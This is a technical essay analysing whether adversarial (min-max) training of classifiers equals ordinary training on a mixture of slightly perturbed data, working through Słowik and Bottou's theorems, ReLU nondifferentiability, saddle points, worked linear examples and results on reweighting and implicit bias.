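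A stored image has only finitely many possible perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. Researchers usually treat pixel values as real numbers when they define the perturbation class, which makes it infinite. For stored images, the difficulties with limits therefore disappear, but any problem with differentiability remains.

That problem arises for networks with ReLU activations, which are common in image classifiers. ReLU(a) is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 0. When a change in the image or the weights moves a unit's input across zero, the gradient of the loss jumps too. The gradient is therefore neither continuous in z nor Lipschitz in w, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply as stated. Słowik and Bottou do not require the loss to be differentiable everywhere. The jumps may average out if the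 images have a smooth density, but an adversary can put many images exactly where the gradient jumps.

The conclusion itself can fail for this reason, even on a bounded domain. Let z lie in [0, 1] and let the loss be zw + ReLU(w − z) + w². The worst-case risk is w² for negative w and w + w² for small positive w, so the minimum is at w = 0. For any z > 0, the loss has positive slope z at w = 0. For z = 0, the loss is ReLU(w) + w², which has slope 0 on the left of w = 0 and slope 1 on the right, so it has no derivative there. So no distribution on [0, 1] has a differentiable risk with zero gradient at w = 0. However, w = 0 still minimizes the risk under the point mass at z = 0, so only the statement about gradients fails.

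### What generalized gradients can repair

Słowik and Bottou suggest in a footnote that one could weaken their assumptions by using local subgradients and supergradients, the slopes of planes that touch a function's graph from below or above. These don't always exist for a ReLU network. For example, four ReLU units can compute |u| − |v|, which has neither at the origin.

The Clarke subgradient, often called the generalized gradient, exists for every locally Lipschitz function. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) defines it as the convex hull of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable. For |w| at w = 0, the nearby slopes are −1 and 1, so the generalized gradient is the interval [−1, 1]. A point is stationary in this sense if its generalized gradient contains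 zero, as it does at every local minimum. By a formula in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019), the generalized gradient of the maximum of finitely many smooth functions is the convex hull used in the sharper form of Theorem 1.

For each example z, let G(z) be the convex hull of all limits of the loss gradient as the example approaches z and the weights approach w*. The separation argument works for ReLU networks on a bounded domain when we replace single gradients with these sets. It shows that there is a distribution in Q_mix under which we can choose one vector from each G(z) so that the chosen vectors average to zero. If there were no such distribution, moving the weights in a single direction would lower every risk at a common rate, as in step 2. In the example above, the distribution is the point mass at z = 0, where G(0) = [0, 1] and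 we choose 0.

This is weaker than saying that the expected risk is stationary. Suppose one example has loss 2ReLU(w) and another has loss −|w|. At w = 0 their generalized gradients are [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so we can choose 0 from both and get an average of zero. But the average of the two losses is w/2, which has slope 1/2 everywhere, so ordinary training on the two examples would move straight past w = 0. The kinks cancel in the average, which we miss when we choose a gradient for each example separately. *Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* (2023) points out the general reason: by Clarke's theorem on averages, the generalized gradient of an average lies inside the average of the generalized gradients, and the two are sure to be equal only when the functions are regular. Convex functions and smooth functions are regular, but −|w| is not, and neither are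 the losses of most deep ReLU networks.

Generalized stationarity is also a weak condition, since it holds at sharp peaks as well as sharp valleys. For example, −|w| and |w| have the same generalized gradient at 0. The gradients that training software computes at kinks may weaken the condition further. Bolte and Pauwels show that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, returns elements of what they call a conservative field, which agrees with the true gradient almost everywhere but can include extra values at kinks. For instance, ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w) equals w, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns a slope of 0 at w = 0 if the software uses 0 for the slope of ReLU there.

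A more practical fix is to replace ReLU(a) with the smooth function log(1 + exp(βa))/β, which differs from it by at most 0.7/β, or less than 0.007 at β = 100. Theorem 2 then applies in full to any robust local minimum on a bounded domain, although M increases with β and the smoothed network may have different robust minima from the original.

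## What the equivalent distribution contains

Theorem 2 guarantees that a robust local minimum has an equivalent distribution P_mix, but it does not show how to find this distribution. For adversarial perturbations, we can still describe P_mix quite closely. It consists of the original examples, each moved by at most κ and keeping its original label, and we can choose the moves to be the strongest possible attacks on the robust model.

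### The same examples, moved slightly

To sample from a mixture of the distributions in Q, we draw an example, choose one of the maps φ at random and apply it. The example keeps its label and moves by at most κ. Weak limits preserve both properties, so within each class P_mix is within infinity-Wasserstein distance κ of the original data.

The infinity-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest κ for which we can pair their samples so that no pair is more than κ apart. It is stricter than an average distance. If 1% of the examples move by 10 and the rest don't move, the average move is 0.1, but the largest is 10.

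Pydi and Jog (2019) showed in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that the ball contains only such moved copies. By definition, any altered distribution in the ball can be paired with the original data, for every n, so that no example moves more than κ + 1/n. These pairings form a tight family, so by Prokhorov's theorem a subsequence converges to a pairing in which no example moves more than κ. Fixing an original image in this limit gives a rule for drawing its altered version. They do this separately for each label, so the labels never change.

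The "right examples" that Słowik and Bottou's theorem supplies are therefore altered copies of the original images. P_mix has the same share of pigs and airplanes as the original data, and no new animals, camera angles or lighting. At κ = 8/255, a sample would look like the original pictures with faint noise. Collecting more natural images would not approximate P_mix, because cameras almost never produce that particular noise.

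The attacker's moves may have to be random for the gradient to be zero, even though randomness doesn't help the attacker raise the worst-case risk. Suppose one training image has two equally damaging versions, and the loss has slope 1 on one and −1 on the other. The robust solution is then stationary for an equal mixture of the two versions, but not for either version alone.

### The moves can be attacks on the robust model

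For finite families, the sharper form of Theorem 1 puts weight only on distributions that attain the worst-case risk. The same is true for adversarial perturbations, because Danskin's theorem extends the slope formula behind that result to infinite families. Suppose s ranges over a compact set and the gradient of g(w, s) in w is continuous in both arguments. As w moves in a direction v, the maximum of g over s changes at a rate equal to the largest ⟨v, ∇_w g(w, s)⟩ among the s that attain the maximum.

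Here s can be a whole distribution of examples, provided the set of allowed distributions is compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) points out that compactness can fail when an attacker chooses among distributions of perturbations. The infinity-Wasserstein ball on a closed and bounded domain is compact because it is tight and contains its weak limits. If the loss is also continuous in the image and meets the conditions of Theorem 2, the proof for the finite case still applies. Some distributions in the ball attain the worst-case risk at the robust local minimum w*. Mixtures of them attain it too, so their gradients at w* form a convex set, which is also closed and bounded. This set must contain the origin, because otherwise the separation lemma and Danskin's theorem would give a direction in which the worst-case risk falls, which is impossible at a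 local minimum.

One of these distributions therefore has zero gradient at w*, and we can take it as P_mix. Its risk at w* equals the average of the highest losses the attacker can cause on each example. A moved example's loss cannot exceed the maximum for its original, so the averages can agree only if almost every example in P_mix reaches that maximum. P_mix is therefore the training data after a perfect attack on w*.

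For a finite dataset, we can also bound the number of altered images needed. With N images and d parameters, the weights on the altered versions must satisfy N equations, one for each image's share of the data, and d more for the zero gradient. Such a linear program always has a solution with at most N + d nonzero weights. For 50,000 images and 10 million parameters, this is at most about 200 versions per image on average.

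### An example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones

A classifier with 101 input features illustrates P_mix. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and each of the 100 weak features has mean 0.1y. All the features have independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.2. The attacker can therefore reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean, moving it from 0.1y to −0.1y, but can only reduce the strong feature's mean from y to 0.8y.

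With unlimited data, ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean. If the strong feature's weight is scaled to 1, each weak feature's weight is 0.1. The average score in favour of the right label is then 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2, and the noise in the score has standard deviation 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, so clean accuracy is 99.8%. The attacker can lower the score by 0.2 times the sum of the weights, or 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. This is more than the average score, so robust accuracy is 38.9%.

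The robust classifier ignores the weak features. It has 97.7% clean accuracy and 94.5% robust accuracy. It also minimizes the worst-case logistic loss when its weight on the strong feature is 6.4. Giving a weak feature any weight would help the attacker more than the classifier, since the feature's mean is only 0.1 and the attacker can shift it by 0.2.

To build P_mix, we shift the strong feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class, so its means become 0.8 and −0.8. We shift each weak feature by 0.1, so its means become 0. The weak features now carry no information about the label, and ordinary logistic regression on this data returns exactly the robust classifier. Theorem 2 doesn't apply as stated because normal noise is unbounded, but we can check directly that the gradient is zero at the robust classifier. The loss is convex, so this classifier is a global minimum.

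The right attack moves the weak features by only half the budget. The robust classifier gives these features zero weight, so shifting them by 0, 0.1 or 0.2 makes for an equally strong attack, but the resulting training sets are very different. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression trained on each shifted dataset and tested on the original distribution, with the strong feature always moved by the full 0.2.

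| Shift of weak features | Their mean for y = 1 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 99.8% | 28.7% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.11 | −0.01 | 95.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 37.7% | 0.01% |

With the full shift of 0.2, the weak features point to the wrong label in the training data, and the resulting classifier does worse than chance on clean inputs. Even an error of 0.01 in the shift lowers robust accuracy by several points, because the same error occurs in 100 features.

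Logistic regression also returns the robust classifier here if we pool equal amounts of the data from the first and last rows, because the weak features are again uninformative. Training on the pooled data gives 94.5% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% and 0.01% for the two datasets separately.

### Why ties between attacks matter

The last row of the table is a counterexample to a claim that many people have used to justify min-max training. Mądry and colleagues derive this claim from Danskin's theorem in an appendix. According to their corollary, if an example is perturbed by any strongest attack on the current model and the gradient of the loss on that example is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Under the full shift, the gradient at the robust classifier is not zero, so the corollary implies that some small step improves on that classifier. But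 the robust classifier already minimizes the worst-case loss, so every step away from it raises that loss.

The error is in the last step of their proof. They show that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and conclude that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference is correct where the loss is differentiable, as it is when only one attack attains the maximum. It can fail when several attacks tie, because the loss can then rise in both directions, as |w| does from zero.

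Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, corrected the corollary, showing that a step based on a single optimal attack can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two attacks tie for the highest loss, and their gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A step against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first attack at rate 10 but raises the loss on the second at rate 8. A step along (−1, 0) lowers both at rate 1. This direction is the negative of the average of the two gradients, so finding it requires both attacks.

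The failure is milder when the loss is convex in the parameters, which it is not for deep networks. In the convex case, according to the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any one strongest attack is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step against a subgradient always moves the parameters closer to the minimum, even if it temporarily raises the loss.

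Larger steps can fail to converge even in a linear model. Suppose we attack the ordinary classifier in the example, train a new one to completion on the attacked data, and repeat with the new classifier. The first attack moves the weak means to −0.1, so the new classifier has negative weak weights. The next attack moves the weak means the other way, to 0.3, and the weights turn positive again. The procedure alternates forever between classifiers with 0.01% and 6.4% robust accuracy, even though each is the best response to the latest attack.

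Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this happens more generally. They study linear classifiers trained with hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. A feature counts as non-robust if the attacker's budget is at least as large as the feature's mean. In each round, the weight on such a feature either becomes zero or changes sign. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier gives those features zero weight. In practice, min-max training takes one small gradient step at a time, so it does not have to cycle this way. But the result shows that an attack on the latest model can be a poor guide to P_mix.

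Latorre and colleagues propose a training method that uses several attacks at once. Since infinitely many attacks may tie, the method approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite sample of them, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than the usual single-attack method early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a common rescaling of the signals between layers. The single-attack method performed better for networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The mistake in the corollary therefore seems to do little harm to standard training. It matters more for building P_mix, because the attacked dataset left at the end of min-max training need not be an equivalent distribution.

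### Equal risk, stationarity and saddle points

Calling robust training equivalent to training on other data may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the robust risk of one classifier equals its ordinary risk on some altered distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) proves this by replacing every example with its worst version for that classifier. The result holds for every classifier, so it does not determine which one training would return. In the example, the ordinary classifier's 38.9% robust accuracy equals its plain accuracy on data with means of 0.8 and −0.1, but training on that data gives the classifier in the last row of the table.

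Tu and colleagues use this equality to bound how much robust risk on new data can exceed robust risk on the training set. The altered distribution changes with the classifier, so they show that it always stays within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original, then bound the worst-case risk over all distributions within that distance.

By Theorem 2, w* is a stationary point of the risk on P_mix, so gradient descent started exactly at w* would stay there. Equal risk does not imply stationarity. The robust classifier has the same risk on all five datasets in the table, but it is stationary only on the one with a shift of 0.1.

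In the strongest sense, equivalence means that w* and P_mix form a saddle point, where w* minimizes the expected risk on P_mix and P_mix is a strongest attack on w*. The robust model is then among the best solutions of ordinary training on P_mix, although other models may do equally well on it. In the example, the robust classifier and its P_mix form a saddle point because the logistic loss is convex in the weights. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee a saddle point for a deep network.

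When a saddle point exists, we may be able to find P_mix without first training a robust model. We would look for the distribution in the ball that is hardest to fit, as in the earlier example with two distributions. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) treats this search as a separate optimization problem.

The same paper cites estimation problems with normally distributed data in which the hardest distribution is also normal and efficient algorithms can compute it. No comparable method exists for photographs and deep networks.

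### When the classifier can be any function

Saddle points do exist if the classifier isn't restricted to a particular kind of model. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog consider two classes and let the classifier be any measurable function (in practice, any function). The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They prove that the lowest possible robust error equals the highest Bayes error the attacker can create by moving each class within its own ball. When the classes have probability densities, an optimal classifier and an optimal attack both exist, and the attack needs no randomness.

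In the example, only the strong feature is informative on P_mix, and its means are 0.8 and −0.8, so no classifier has an error below 5.5% there. Since the attacker can produce P_mix from the original data, no classifier, including a deep network of any size, can have a robust error below 5.5% on the original data. The robust linear classifier attains this bound.

In practice, training minimizes a smoother loss instead of the error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the theory to such losses and to data without densities. The loss may be any function φ of the score for the correct label, convex or not, that is nonnegative, never increases, tends to zero as the score grows and is lower semicontinuous (its value never jumps upward in the limit). They prove that the lowest robust risk equals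 the lowest ordinary risk on the attacked data, maximized over all allowed attacks. They also prove that an optimal function f* and an optimal attacked distribution P* exist, provided f* may take infinite values.

A function and an attacked distribution are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold:

- P* is a strongest attack on f*, so the ordinary risk of f* on P* equals its robust risk on the original data.
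- At practically every point of P*, f* gives the score that minimizes the expected loss there, given how likely each label is at that point under P*.

By the second condition, f* solves ordinary training on P*. So for unrestricted classifiers, there is always a dataset of slightly moved examples on which a robust optimum is also an ordinary optimum. Every optimal P* is a strongest attack on every optimal f*, and some optimal attacks work for all the permitted losses at once.

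Frank and Niles-Weed take this to suggest that adversarial examples are a property of the data distribution, not of a specific model. This would explain why attacks transfer between models, since a network close to the optimum should be vulnerable to the same P*. The transfer experiments of Mądry and colleagues provide some support. For their wide CIFAR-10 network with min-max training, attacks made for an independently trained copy reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%. That is well over half the drop caused by equally long attacks on the network itself, which reduced accuracy to 50.0%.

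But the theorem concerns attacks on optimal robust classifiers, and most of the vulnerability people want to explain is in ordinary ones. In the same experiments, attacks transferred between two ordinary wide networks reduced accuracy to 0.0%, which the theorem does not predict. In the example with 101 features, the ordinary classifier is right on 87.1% of P_mix and 69.2% of the version that pools two datasets, but on only 38.9% of the data under an attack designed for it. Its robust error is therefore 61.1%, of which only 5.5 points are unavoidable for this data and budget. The other 55.6 points arise because the classifier uses features that help on the original distribution but that the attacker can reverse. So the data distribution determines the minimum robust error, and how far a model exceeds that minimum depends on how we train it.

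A low robust loss doesn't guarantee a low robust error. Suppose the labels in some small region are fair coin flips, and the attacker can move any point in the region to any other. A classifier that always gives the same label there is wrong half the time. A classifier whose scores are tiny but alternate in sign is wrong every time under attack, because the attacker can always move the point to one whose score has the wrong sign. Yet under a convex loss such as the logistic loss, the second classifier's robust loss is almost the lowest possible, since a score of zero is the best response to a coin flip. In 2022, Meunier and colleagues showed that a family of losses in practical use has this defect, a result that Frank and Niles-Weed describe as alarming. Frank and Niles-Weed later characterized which losses avoid it, with the help of their own duality theorems.

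### Restricted models and random choice

A real network can't represent every function, and the saddle point may disappear when the set of models is restricted. Suppose an image has two allowed versions and we have only two models, one correct only on the first version and the other correct only on the second. Whichever model we choose, the attacker picks the version it gets wrong, so the robust error is 100%. But on any mixture of the two versions, one of the models has an error of at most 50%. No dataset makes the lowest ordinary error as high as the robust error, so there is no saddle point.

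Choosing a model at random closes this gap. If we flip a coin to pick the model for each input, after the attacker has committed to a version, the error is 50% whatever the attacker does. Such a random choice, called a mixed strategy, restores the minimax equality for finite sets of models and attacks, and for compact sets with continuous losses, because the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities. The hardest distribution is then an equal mixture of the two versions. Both models minimize the ordinary error on it, so ordinary training could return either one, although neither has any robustness on its own.

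Whether a single model is enough depends on how the game is defined. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues that no equilibrium exists when both the classifier and the attacker are deterministic. That result assumes the attacker changes an example only when doing so would alter the prediction. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the attacker changes examples even when the prediction stays the same, and an equilibrium with a single classifier exists.

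If the loss is convex in the model's output, averaging the outputs of two models gives a worst-case loss no higher than choosing between the models at random. A single network of twice the width can compute this average. Very wide networks should therefore come closer to having a saddle point in terms of the functions they represent, which gives some support to Słowik and Bottou's conjecture about overparameterized models. Gradient descent on the weights may still fail to find the function at that saddle point.

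## Why a stationary point need not be what training finds

Theorem 2 guarantees that the gradient on P_mix is zero at the robust solution w*. The training claim also requires w* to be a minimum that gradient descent would reach, and this can fail in several ways.

### When the robust solution is a maximum

Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two risks:

C₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw² and C₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw².

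The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the small positive number ε only ensures that each risk has a minimum. The larger of the two risks is smallest at w = 0, where both equal 0.76. Their slopes there are 0.42 and −0.42, so only the equal mixture has zero gradient. Its second derivative at that point is about −0.64 + 2ε, so the worst-case solution is a local maximum of the mixture's risk unless ε is above 0.32.

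With ε = 0.01, gradient descent on the equal mixture goes to w ≈ 2.76 or w ≈ −2.76 from any starting point except 0. The average risk falls from 0.76 to 0.10, but the worst-case risk rises from 0.76 to 1.07. The minima of all other mixtures are also more than 1.37 away from zero, where the worst-case risk is at least 1.00. In this example, min-max training finds w = 0, which ordinary training can't find on any mixture of the two distributions. A step against the gradient of whichever risk is larger always moves w towards 0, so min-max training converges there with shrinking steps.

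The same problem is well known in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks, often by minimizing a weighted sum of their losses. If we plot C₁ against C₂ for every w, each choice of weights finds a point where a straight line touches the plot from below. No choice of weights finds the solutions where the trade-off curve bulges away from the origin. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this with minimizing a weighted maximum, which can find solutions everywhere on the curve. In a synthetic test in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), 100 runs with weighted sums found only extreme solutions, which are very good at one task and bad at the other.

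Suppose K risks tie for the maximum at w*, and the only linear relation among their gradients is the one that makes the mixture stationary. Near w*, the points where all K risks stay equal form a surface with K − 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. On that surface the mixture's risk equals the worst-case risk, so it can't fall as we move away from w*. The mixture's risk can therefore curve downwards in at most K − 1 independent directions, however many parameters the model has. With two groups of people and a million parameters, there is at most one such direction, but one is enough for gradient descent to escape w*. For an attacker with a huge number of tied attacks, the bound is weak.

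### How far overparameterization helps

Słowik and Bottou reply that overparameterization often solves this problem. They rely on *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), in which Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed exact Hessians for small networks, one of them with about 5,000 parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature in different directions. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were large and positive.

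Some negative eigenvalues remained even though training continued well after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. The share of negative eigenvalues stayed the same across networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, all trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. These experiments support the view that downward curvature is weak where training ends, but not that extra width removes it.

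The curvature measurements by Sagun and colleagues are also subject to a selection effect, because they were made where ordinary training had ended up, and gradient descent tends to move away from places where the risk curves sharply downwards. If a robust solution were at such a place, ordinary training would not find it. One could test this directly by computing the Hessian of the risk on P_mix for a network produced by min-max training.

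A decomposition that Sagun and colleagues use shows when the reply should work. If the loss is a convex function of the network's output f, the Hessian is the average of two terms:

ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The first term never contributes negative curvature. The second is zero when the network fits each example so well that ℓ′ is zero. If the network at w* fits all of P_mix this well, the loss has no negative curvature at w*, and w* is a minimum.

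But this success makes the theorem mostly trivial. We can choose P_mix to be a strongest attack on w*, so if the loss is zero on P_mix, it is zero on every allowed version of practically every image. Then w* minimizes the expected risk on every distribution in the family, including the original photographs, so P_mix is not special. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) finds the same trade-off for linear networks that share a hidden layer between tasks. It gives an example with three tasks and one hidden unit where no weighting of the task losses leads to the solution that balances all three. With at least as many hidden units as tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, and minimizing the loss under any positive weighting gives that solution.

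Even the best ImageNet model mentioned earlier misclassifies more than a third of attacked test images, so the second term need not be small on the full distribution of images.

### The converse and its constants

Conversely, let P_mix be any mixture of distributions in Q, and let w* be a local minimum of the expected risk under P_mix. Then w* is also a local minimum of the calibrated worst-case problem with constants r_P = C_P(w*) (Słowik and Bottou, Theorem 3).

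With these constants, every term C_P(w) − r_P is zero at w*, so the worst case there is zero. If w* were not a local minimum of the worst case, there would be points w arbitrarily close to w* where the worst case is negative. At such a point, C_P(w) < C_P(w*) for every P in Q. The mixture's risk is an average of these risks, so it would also be lower, which contradicts the choice of w*.

This does not guarantee that training on a mixture gives robustness, because the constants depend on the model that training returns. The original data belong to the attacker's family, because the attacker may leave every image unchanged. An ordinary network at a local minimum of its training risk is therefore also at a local minimum of a calibrated adversarial problem, however vulnerable it is. The constant for each attack is the network's loss under that attack. In the earlier example with 101 features,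 the ordinary classifier, with 38.9% robust accuracy, and the robust classifier both satisfy Theorem 3.

The theorem is more useful when the loss is convex, because Słowik and Bottou show that solving calibrated worst-case problems is then exactly equivalent to training on suitable mixtures. But someone who has already fixed the calibration constants, for instance at zero, still has to find the corresponding mixture.

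### Searching for the weights

A common way to search is to alternate between training the model and adjusting the mixture. The Lagrangian algorithm that Słowik and Bottou describe starts with equal weights on K datasets of equal size and repeats these steps:

1. Continue training the model on the datasets with the current weights λ_k.
2. Measure the risk c_k on each dataset.
3. Compute δ_k proportional to exp(β(c_k − r_k)), scaled to sum to one. The larger β is, the more this favours the dataset with the highest calibrated risk.
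4. Replace λ_k with (tλ_k + δ_k)/(t + 1), where t starts at K and grows by one each round.

When β is infinite, each round amounts to adding another copy of the worst dataset. In the earlier convex example with risks (w − 1)² and 4(w + 1)², the equal mixture gives w = −0.6, where P₁ has the higher risk. The algorithm then adds a copy of P₁'s example, and the minimum of the resulting 2:1 dataset is the worst-case solution.

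For nonconvex losses, Słowik and Bottou consider what happens when the algorithm slightly increases the weight on P₁. Up to scale, it then minimizes C_old + aC₁, where C_old is the old mixture's risk and a is positive. Suppose training moves from w* to a new minimum w′ with a lower value of this sum. If C_old has not fallen, C₁ must have, which is the purpose of the added weight. Otherwise, training has escaped to a better region, and the model has improved, though the weights chosen so far may no longer suit that region. They expect such escapes to be rare, since gradient descent on neural networks usually follows one slowly descending path.

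The model may also stay at w* no matter how much weight P₁ gets. The algorithm then ends up training on P₁ alone without lowering C₁, which suggests that the model can't do better on that distribution. Słowik and Bottou consider this the most worrying case in practice, because no worst-case method can help.

In the remaining case, which occurs in the tanh example, w* stops being a minimum at some threshold and the model jumps to a distant minimum. The table shows the minimum that gradient descent reaches with ε = 0.01 if it starts on the right and the weight on P₁ gradually increases.

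| Weight on P₁ | w | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.76 | 1.07 | −0.87 |
| 75% | 2.43 | 1.06 | −0.83 |
| 93% | 1.51 | 1.01 | −0.45 |
| 94% | −3.04 | −0.87 | 1.09 |

Between 93% and 94%, the minimum on the right disappears, and the model slides past w = 0 to the other side. P₂ is now the worst distribution, so the algorithm adds weight to it until the model slides back, and the model never settles at w = 0.

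Słowik and Bottou conclude that users of such algorithms needn't worry about stationary points that are not minima, since the algorithm won't find them and a larger network will probably make them disappear. This is sensible advice for someone who has already decided to use the algorithm, but these are the cases that matter if we want to know whether data can replace min-max training. In their 2021 version, they state that the algorithm fails to find worst-case minima that are not also minima of the mixture.

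### Every model is optimal on some dataset

Mixtures of the given distributions can fail to have a minimum at w*, but if we may also choose the labels, we can always construct a dataset that has one. This holds for any classifier that outputs probabilities and trains with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. We take any collection of images and draw a label for each one at random from the probabilities predicted by the model at w*. That model then minimizes the expected risk on this data.

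To see why, suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a pig and 0.1 of being an airplane. We label it "pig" 90% of the time and "airplane" 10% of the time. A model that predicts "pig" with probability p has an expected loss of

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

The derivative is −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.9. The loss there is 0.325, compared with 0.470 at p = 0.99 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. In general, if q is the model's prediction and p is another model's, the expected loss of p is

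H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The entropy H(q) does not depend on p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Since this holds for every image, no model can have a lower average loss than the one with p = q.

For a robust network, this gives a global minimum, which is more than Theorem 2 provides, and the proof requires neither tightness nor an attacker. But the same argument works for a network that fails under every attack, or one that classifies every pig as an airplane. The existence of a dataset on which a robust model is optimal therefore does not help explain why other models are vulnerable. We also need the robust model before we can build the dataset.

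Theorem 2 adds two restrictions for adversarial perturbations: examples keep their original labels and stay within the attacker's budget. These restrictions rule out some models. Suppose a dataset has two points, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.5. A linear model gives x the score wx, and we train it with logistic loss plus a small penalty μw². Each point stays on its original side of zero after any allowed move, so the logistic loss falls as w grows. The penalty can balance this only if w is positive, so the model with w = −1, which gets both points wrong, isn't stationary for any distribution that Theorem 2 allows. That model is still optimal for the logistic loss on data labeled with its own predictions.

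The restrictions do not rule out ordinary vulnerable networks, because the original data also satisfy them. The robust solution differs in that P_mix can also be a strongest attack on it. If w* also minimizes the expected risk on that P_mix, then w* and P_mix form a saddle point, and no model can have a lower worst-case risk.

### Several models can fit the same data

Even if the robust model is a global minimum on P_mix, other models may be too. In the dataset with two points, the robust classifier with score f(x) = x is correct on every allowed input. For any loss that falls as the score for the correct label rises, the strongest attack moves the points to 0.5 and −0.5, so these two points make up P_mix. Now consider

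g(x) = 16.2x(x² − 0.36)(x² − 0.81).

At 0.5 and −0.5, g has the same scores as f up to rounding, so the two have the same loss on P_mix under any loss function. g also classifies the original points correctly, with scores of about 1.97 and −1.97. But g(0.75) is about −0.61, so the attacker can change the predicted label of the point at 1 by moving it to 0.75. Moving the point at −1 to −0.75 changes its label too. So g has 100% accuracy on both P_mix and the original data, but 0% robust accuracy.

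A different dataset would expose g. If we spread the training points evenly over all the allowed positions, a classifier with zero error must be correct almost everywhere the attacker can reach. Similarly, if the images cover the whole domain and we label them with the robust model's own predictions, that model is the only continuous function that minimizes the cross-entropy. In one dimension, a few dozen points would cover the allowed interval well. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, ways to move each one up or down by the full budget, which is more than any real dataset can cover.

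With a finite dataset, the training method determines whether the result is f or g. Overparameterized models typically have many global minima, and researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach a particular one its implicit bias. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that for a shallow ReLU network with squared loss, trained on random data of sufficiently high dimension, gradient descent ends close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data exactly. A small weight norm does not guarantee robustness, and in some problems gradient descent tends to reach non-robust solutions even though robust ones exist.

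### Reweighting makes little difference to large models

Implicit bias also undermines the mixture weights. When a network has nearly zero loss on every example, its risk on every mixture of those examples is also nearly zero. Słowik and Bottou acknowledge that overparameterization "dilutes the practical meaning" of both worst-case training and rebalancing, since regularization then determines which of the many solutions training returns.

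In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a strong form of this. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training. Their theory covers any method that weights each training example and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, even if the weights change during training. This includes fixed reweighting and many forms of DRO, such as the method Sagawa and colleagues used for groups.

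The idea is easiest to see in linear regression with more parameters than examples. The gradient of the squared loss on example x_i is a multiple of x_i, so each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination takes the starting parameters to a perfect fit. The example weights therefore affect the path and speed of training, but not the solution it reaches. This holds if the learning rate is small enough and the weights converge to positive values. A weight of zero would remove an example and could change the solution.

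For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the parameters (1, −1, 0), whether the two data points have equal weights or one has ten times the other's weight. The weights mattered in the earlier one-parameter example because no value of w could fit both data points.

Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks with smooth activations, which behave almost like linear models during training. With squared loss, if a reweighted network and an ordinary one start from the same point, the difference between their outputs shrinks to zero as the width grows. With weak regularization, the outputs differ by at most about √ε if the final training loss is below ε. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the largest-margin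 classifier, which is the same for all positive example weights.

They also tested this on six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, even with a regularization strength of 0.1. With a strength of 10, the three methods reached different solutions, but these no longer fitted the training data completely.

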